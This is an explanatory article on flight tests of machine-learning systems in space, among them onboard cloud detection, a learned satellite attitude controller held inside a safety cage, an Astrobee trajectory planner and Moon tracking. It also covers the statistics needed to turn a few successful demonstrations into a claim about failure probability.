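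### Radiation and a network's weights

Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect on a neural network depends on which bit flips. Suppose a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping the last bit changes it by about one part in eight million, which is harmless. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the network's answer will probably be obvious nonsense. Flips with moderate effects, such as doubling the weight or making it negative, may be the most dangerous because the network could then give an answer that is wrong but plausible.

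An error in a stored weight affects every image until the software reloads the network. Operators can find it with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file of weights, which changes if the file does. A checksum can't reveal an error that occurs during a calculation. To detect that kind of error, the software has to repeat the calculation and compare the answers, as in SAFEXPLAIN's simulated spacecraft approach.

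Flight experience with such errors is limited. In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) flew a commercial graphics processor on a small satellite for about a year. Before launch, engineers tested seven solid-state drives in a proton beam. They expected the drive model they chose to need a restart once every two years and to have a 10% chance of failing permanently in that time. File-system checks found no corrupted files after six or twelve months in orbit.

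But the drive was switched on for only about 45 hours that year. If these interruptions affect only a powered drive, the expected number of interruptions was about 0.003, so seeing none barely tests the estimate. The team also noticed no sign of radiation effects in the processor, but it didn't test the processor's calculations in orbit, so an error that slightly shifted the network's outline of an object could have gone unnoticed.

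### Errors that waste data

The European Space Agency (ESA) launched ΦSat-1 in September 2020 to test CloudScout, a network that detects whether an image contains significant cloud. If it does, the satellite discards the image (*Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection*, 2023). This saves the time and power needed to send useless images to the ground.

*Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (2025) reports that CloudScout reached 92% accuracy with 1% false positives. Developers synthesised the test images from the data of another satellite, Sentinel-2. The figures therefore describe the network's performance on the ground, and its accuracy on images from ΦSat-1's own camera could differ.

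False positives matter most here because each one discards a clear image, which is also the evidence of the mistake. Operators can only find out how often this happens by downlinking a sample of the images the satellite would have discarded. If 300 randomly chosen rejects included no clear images, the zero-failure formula would put the share of wrong rejections at no more than about 1%. ESA launched a successor, ΦSat-2, in August 2024.

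OPS-SAT, an ESA satellite on which outside teams could test software, flew from December 2019 until it re-entered the atmosphere in May 2024. Experimenters used it to classify images and to train a fault-detection model on live data. Lupu and colleagues list that training as the first time an onboard model was retrained with data from its own flight. *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (2022) describes an ESA competition to develop models that could run on the satellite. The HOPAS experiment was meant to let a learned agent adjust the commands of OPS-SAT's conventional attitude controller, the software that turns the satellite. According to Djebko and colleagues, full control by the agent was tested only in simulation and on the ground.

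In 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and two companies let a network influence where a satellite pointed. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, describe the procedure, which avoids photographing clouds:

1. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground it will reach 60 to 90 seconds later.
2. While it turns back to look down, a neural network marks the clouds in the image.
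3. The software adds up the cloud along the direction of flight and selects the clearest strip.
4. It looks up the roll angle for that strip in a table calculated on the ground, and the satellite photographs the strip.

The table is a simple but effective protection because it limits the network to angles that engineers approved in advance. At worst, a wrong choice produces a picture of clouds.

In flight, the camera's colour bands no longer lined up when it looked forward at a tilt of 50 degrees, because it reads them one after another. The early classifiers compared several bands, so the team replaced them with one that uses a single band and began testing a correction for the misalignment. The team also had to correct for the Earth's rotation, which can move the target by up to 42 kilometres in 90 seconds.

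This experiment has unusually good ground truth because the second photograph shows whether the chosen strip was clear, but that isn't enough to tell whether the network chose better than chance. The team had carried out eight tests by 29 August 2025 and reports a successful demonstration without giving a success rate. If half of all strips were clear, choosing at random would produce six or more clear pictures out of eight about 14% of the time. To measure the network's benefit, the team would need many more tests, including some with the strip chosen at random.

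CogniSAT-6 had run networks for cloud, surface water and heat more than 30 times by March 2025, according to JPL (2025). In a November 2024 run, software on the satellite classified 21% of an area near Valencia as flooded.

A newer JPL experiment uses a general model instead of one trained for a single task. NAVI-Orbital runs Google's compact Gemma 3 model on the satellite YAM-9, and operators tell it in ordinary language what to look for. 24tv.ua's *Супутник уперше сам зрозумів, що бачить із космосу* reports that the model correctly classified 88.2% of 7,960 images in tests on the ground, but had run only twice in orbit. Changing the instruction is much quicker than uploading new software, but it in effect creates a new function, and the 88.2% doesn't measure how often the model will overlook a flooded bridge, for example. According to Loft Orbital, JPL has arranged more flights of its AI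 software on the company's satellites through 2028.

### A planner on the space station

When a network helps to steer, engineers usually put conventional software between its output and the motors. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone tested such an arrangement on 13 February 2025 (*Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, 2025). They used Astrobee, a 30-centimetre cube that moves around inside the station by blowing out cabin air.

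A conventional solver plans the robot's path by starting from a rough guess, normally a straight line, and improving it until the path respects the limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. The team trained a network on about 13,000 solved examples to supply a better guess, known as a warm start. Because the solver still enforces the limits, a poor guess should slow the planning rather than cause a collision.

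| Type of path | Planning time from a straight line | Planning time from the network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| With rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

When obstacles were unfamiliar, the network usually proposed an impossible path, such as one straight through the obstacle, and the solver had to repair it. The architecture worked as intended, because the network's failure to generalise caused only a delay of about a second and a half.

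The network may still have influenced the final path. Banerjee and colleagues write that both starting points led to the same solution, but the average control effort they report was 32% lower with the network's guess for familiar obstacles and 12% higher for unfamiliar ones. This type of solver can settle on different paths from different starting points, so a safety argument should rely on the solver's checks and not on the paths being the same.

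The session lasted four hours and included 18 trajectories. The obstacles existed only in software, so the robot could not hit one. Ground operators could take over by remote control, the software could abort a run, and a second robot was docked as a spare.

The more serious difficulty was outside the planner, in the robot's position estimate. Astrobee estimates its position by recognising visual features on the station's walls, and the estimate drifted in areas with few features. The solver relies on this estimate to keep the robot away from obstacles. If it requires 10 centimetres of clearance and the estimate is wrong by 15, a path can pass every check and still touch the wall. The team chose areas with more features and reduced the robot's rotation, which made the tests safer but also easier.

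### A learned controller in a cage

In the InnoCube experiment, the network had more direct control because it commanded the satellite's reaction wheels, internal wheels whose spin turns the satellite the opposite way. Djebko and colleagues trained the controller by trial and error in a simulator, then uploaded it. On 30 October 2025, it turned the satellite to the commanded attitude, took 114 seconds to settle, and then held it within 1 degree on each axis.

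The network worked inside a "safety cage", an architecture that ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends. ECSS is the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, through which ESA, national agencies and industry agree on common standards. On InnoCube, the cage limited the wheels' speed and acceleration regardless of the network's commands. A separate monitor switched the controller off if the satellite exceeded a limit, such as a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second.

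Physics makes the limit on wheel speed a strong protection. If satellite and wheels start at rest, a wheel can give the satellite a rotation of at most

wheel inertia × wheel speed / satellite inertia.

At its limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute, or 157 radians per second, the wheel can turn the satellite at no more than 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ × 157 / 0.0428 ≈ 0.21 radians per second, about 12 degrees per second, whatever the network outputs. The satellite turns much more easily about its long axis, where even the lower limit of 700 revolutions per minute allows about 24 degrees per second. For that axis, the operators also depend on the monitor.

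Switching the controller off is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power while it tumbles. A spacecraft ten metres from a space station needs a working conventional controller to back away, so the same safety cage would protect it much less.

In two series of tests in December 2025, the learned controller completed all 13 manoeuvres within its 1-degree target. InnoCube's conventional controller completed five of 13 by the same measure, though its designers built it for a mission that needed only 17-degree accuracy. In the series that repeated a single manoeuvre, the learned controller took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 in simulation. The real wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds, which the simulator had not included. The learned controller still met its target, but simulation alone would have greatly overestimated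 its speed.

The 1-degree figure also depends on the satellite's own gyroscope. The team calculated the attitude by adding up the gyroscope's rotation measurements, with no outside reference. If the gyroscope had a constant error of 0.01 degrees per second, the satellite would drift by 9 degrees during a 15-minute experiment while its telemetry showed it holding still. This method is acceptable for comparing two controllers, but not for establishing where the satellite actually pointed.

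### Following the Moon

Lupu and colleagues connected a learned vision system to a satellite's attitude control. A network outlined the Moon in images from a thermal camera, a filter smoothed the Moon's position, and the conventional control system turned the satellite towards it. The satellite has no propulsion, so even a complete failure could not have caused a collision. Its antennas work in almost any attitude, and a flight computer cuts the power to the experiment, usually in under an hour.

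The team made seven attempts between November 2025 and January 2026. The code crashed in the first, and the filter diverged in the second. In the next three, the satellite swung back and forth past the Moon. It tracked the Moon well only in the last two, with average errors of 7 and 14 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide.

The satellite swung back and forth mainly because of a mistake in ordinary software. Engineers had accidentally set the control gain to 2, so when the Moon was 10 pixels to the left, the satellite turned by 20. With a gain of g, one correction changes an error e to (1 − g) × e. A gain of 2 turns an error of 10 pixels into −10, so the satellite keeps overshooting, while a gain of ½ reduces the error to 5, then 2.5. The camera software also kept a queue of four frames, which made the swinging worse because the system was reacting to where the Moon had been.

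The team shortened the queue, doubled the frame rate and reduced the gain in two steps. The good results also came after the network was retrained in December, but the three January runs before the final changes used the same weights and still failed, which points to the control loop as the cause. The last step changed both the gain and a smoothing filter, so the flights don't separate their effects.

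A test that measured only how well the network outlines the Moon would have missed all this. The flight was valuable mostly because it put the network into a complete system with real delays.

### Pose estimation on the ground

A spacecraft docking with another must estimate the other's pose (its position and orientation), which is much harder than locating the Moon in an image. Developers would need thousands of photographs of the target in orbit, each labelled with the target's exact pose. Nobody has these, so developers train on computer-generated images and test on photographs of a mock-up.

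The best-known collection is SPEED+, which researchers at Stanford University and ESA released in 2021. It contains about 60,000 synthetic images of Tango, a satellite from the Swedish PRISMA mission, and 9,531 laboratory photographs of a mock-up. Robotic arms moved the camera and the mock-up, so the researchers know the true pose in each photograph. They took 6,740 in diffuse light that imitates sunlight reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight.

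Networks trained only on the synthetic images typically estimated orientation to within a few degrees on new synthetic images, but were wrong by tens of degrees on the laboratory photographs. An error of 30 degrees would misplace a docking port one metre from the satellite's centre by about half a metre. This drop in accuracy is direct evidence of the gap between synthetic and real data, one of safe.trAIn's unresolved concerns.

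Entrants in an ESA competition reduced the average error to a few degrees, for example by varying the synthetic images more widely or adapting their networks to unlabelled laboratory photographs. Such adaptation makes the laboratory a weaker substitute for space, because a network that has adjusted to the laboratory's lamps may do well there and still lose accuracy in orbit. The size of that loss is still unknown.

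An average can also hide rare, very large errors. If a network is wrong by 1 degree on 98% of images but mistakes the front of the satellite for the back on the other 2%, with errors of 100 degrees, its average error is about 3 degrees. A network that is always wrong by 3 degrees has the same average and is much safer to dock with. Engineers therefore need to know what share of errors are too large for the manoeuvre, and whether these occur in single images or throughout an approach.

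Flight data are still scarce. An earlier Stanford study used 25 images of Tango from the PRISMA mission. By the zero-failure formula, even a perfect score on those would allow an error rate of up to 11%. Images from one approach also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than independent images would. Laboratory photographs may lack defects that appear in flight. Thermal images from the Moon-tracking flight contained streaks, which the team attributes to the Sun crossing the camera's view as the satellite turned, and some were overexposed. That task was much easier than docking because the network only had to find one bright shape, not estimate its distance or orientation.

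### Sending corrections to orbit

Teams can replace a model after launch if it is small enough. InnoCube's controller takes up about 105 kilobytes, and the satellite can store several versions. After operators tightened the safety limits, Djebko and colleagues retrained the controller on the ground to stay within them and uploaded the new version.

Lupu and colleagues did some of the training in orbit. They uploaded labels for 40 images of the Moon, and the satellite trained the network in about 13 minutes. The labels took 172 kilobytes, compared with 6.5 megabytes for a new set of weights. Training in orbit therefore saves radio time, but it produces a model that nobody on the ground has examined. The team tried the new model on more images in September before letting it influence the satellite's pointing in November. A mission that trained its navigation network this way would need a similar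 waiting period, a test set kept out of training, and the old version ready to restore.

Failures can also lead to better ground tests. Before launch, Lupu and colleagues had tested the power supply with a long series of matrix multiplications, which used more power on average than training would. But when they ran training on a ground copy of the hardware, short spikes of current cut the power after about 30 seconds. The team lowered the processor's power setting from 20 watts to 15. Engineers who repeat this test should run the actual training program, since a heavier average load did not reproduce the fault.

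InnoCube's cage also needs a new test. It never had to intervene, so the flights don't show that it would have stopped a faulty controller. Operators can change its limits by radio, so they could temporarily lower the rotation limit to 2 degrees per second and command an ordinary turn. This would test the monitor and the shutdown without putting the satellite at risk.

### What the European guidance covers

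The ECSS handbook, published on 15 November 2024, gives advice on selecting and checking data, training and testing models, and running them inside a safety cage. Hedegaard explains in *Advancing the European Space Industry with AI* that ECSS wrote it because its existing software standards do not easily accommodate machine learning. As a handbook, it supports the standards but does not impose requirements.

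It concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a dataset. InnoCube's controller was trained by reinforcement learning, using rewards in a simulator. Its developers could use the cage, but the advice on preparing a dataset does not directly apply to a simulator that omits the wheels' delays.

In October 2025, ECSS (2025) listed a new standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on the engineering, verification and validation of machine-learning software, as still in production. A separate ESA project has developed a testing framework with three use cases, including vision-based navigation, as a step towards extending the handbook.

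### From a demonstration to a failure probability

A successful flight shows that the function ran on that hardware, in that environment, for that period. This is useful evidence, because a design can fail in orbit for reasons that no simulation included, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. InnoCube's 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a failure probability of up to 21% per manoeuvre, and even that figure assumes independent trials, although seven of them were nearly the same turn. The Moon tracker's two successes out of two with its final settings are compatible with a failure probability of up to 78%.

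Docking would need much higher reliability, because a navigation network can account for only part of the 1-in-1,000 collision risk that NASA allows. Demonstrating even a 1-in-1,000 failure rate per approach would take about 3,000 approaches without a failure, or 58 years at one approach a week.

Operators could collect evidence faster by running the same network in shadow mode on every spacecraft that docks by conventional means. The conventional system would keep each approach safe and provide a reference pose to compare with the network's. If 15 spacecraft a year took part, reaching the 299 approaches needed for a 1% limit would take about 20 years, provided nobody changed the network. Each approach counts only once because its thousands of images are too alike to count separately.
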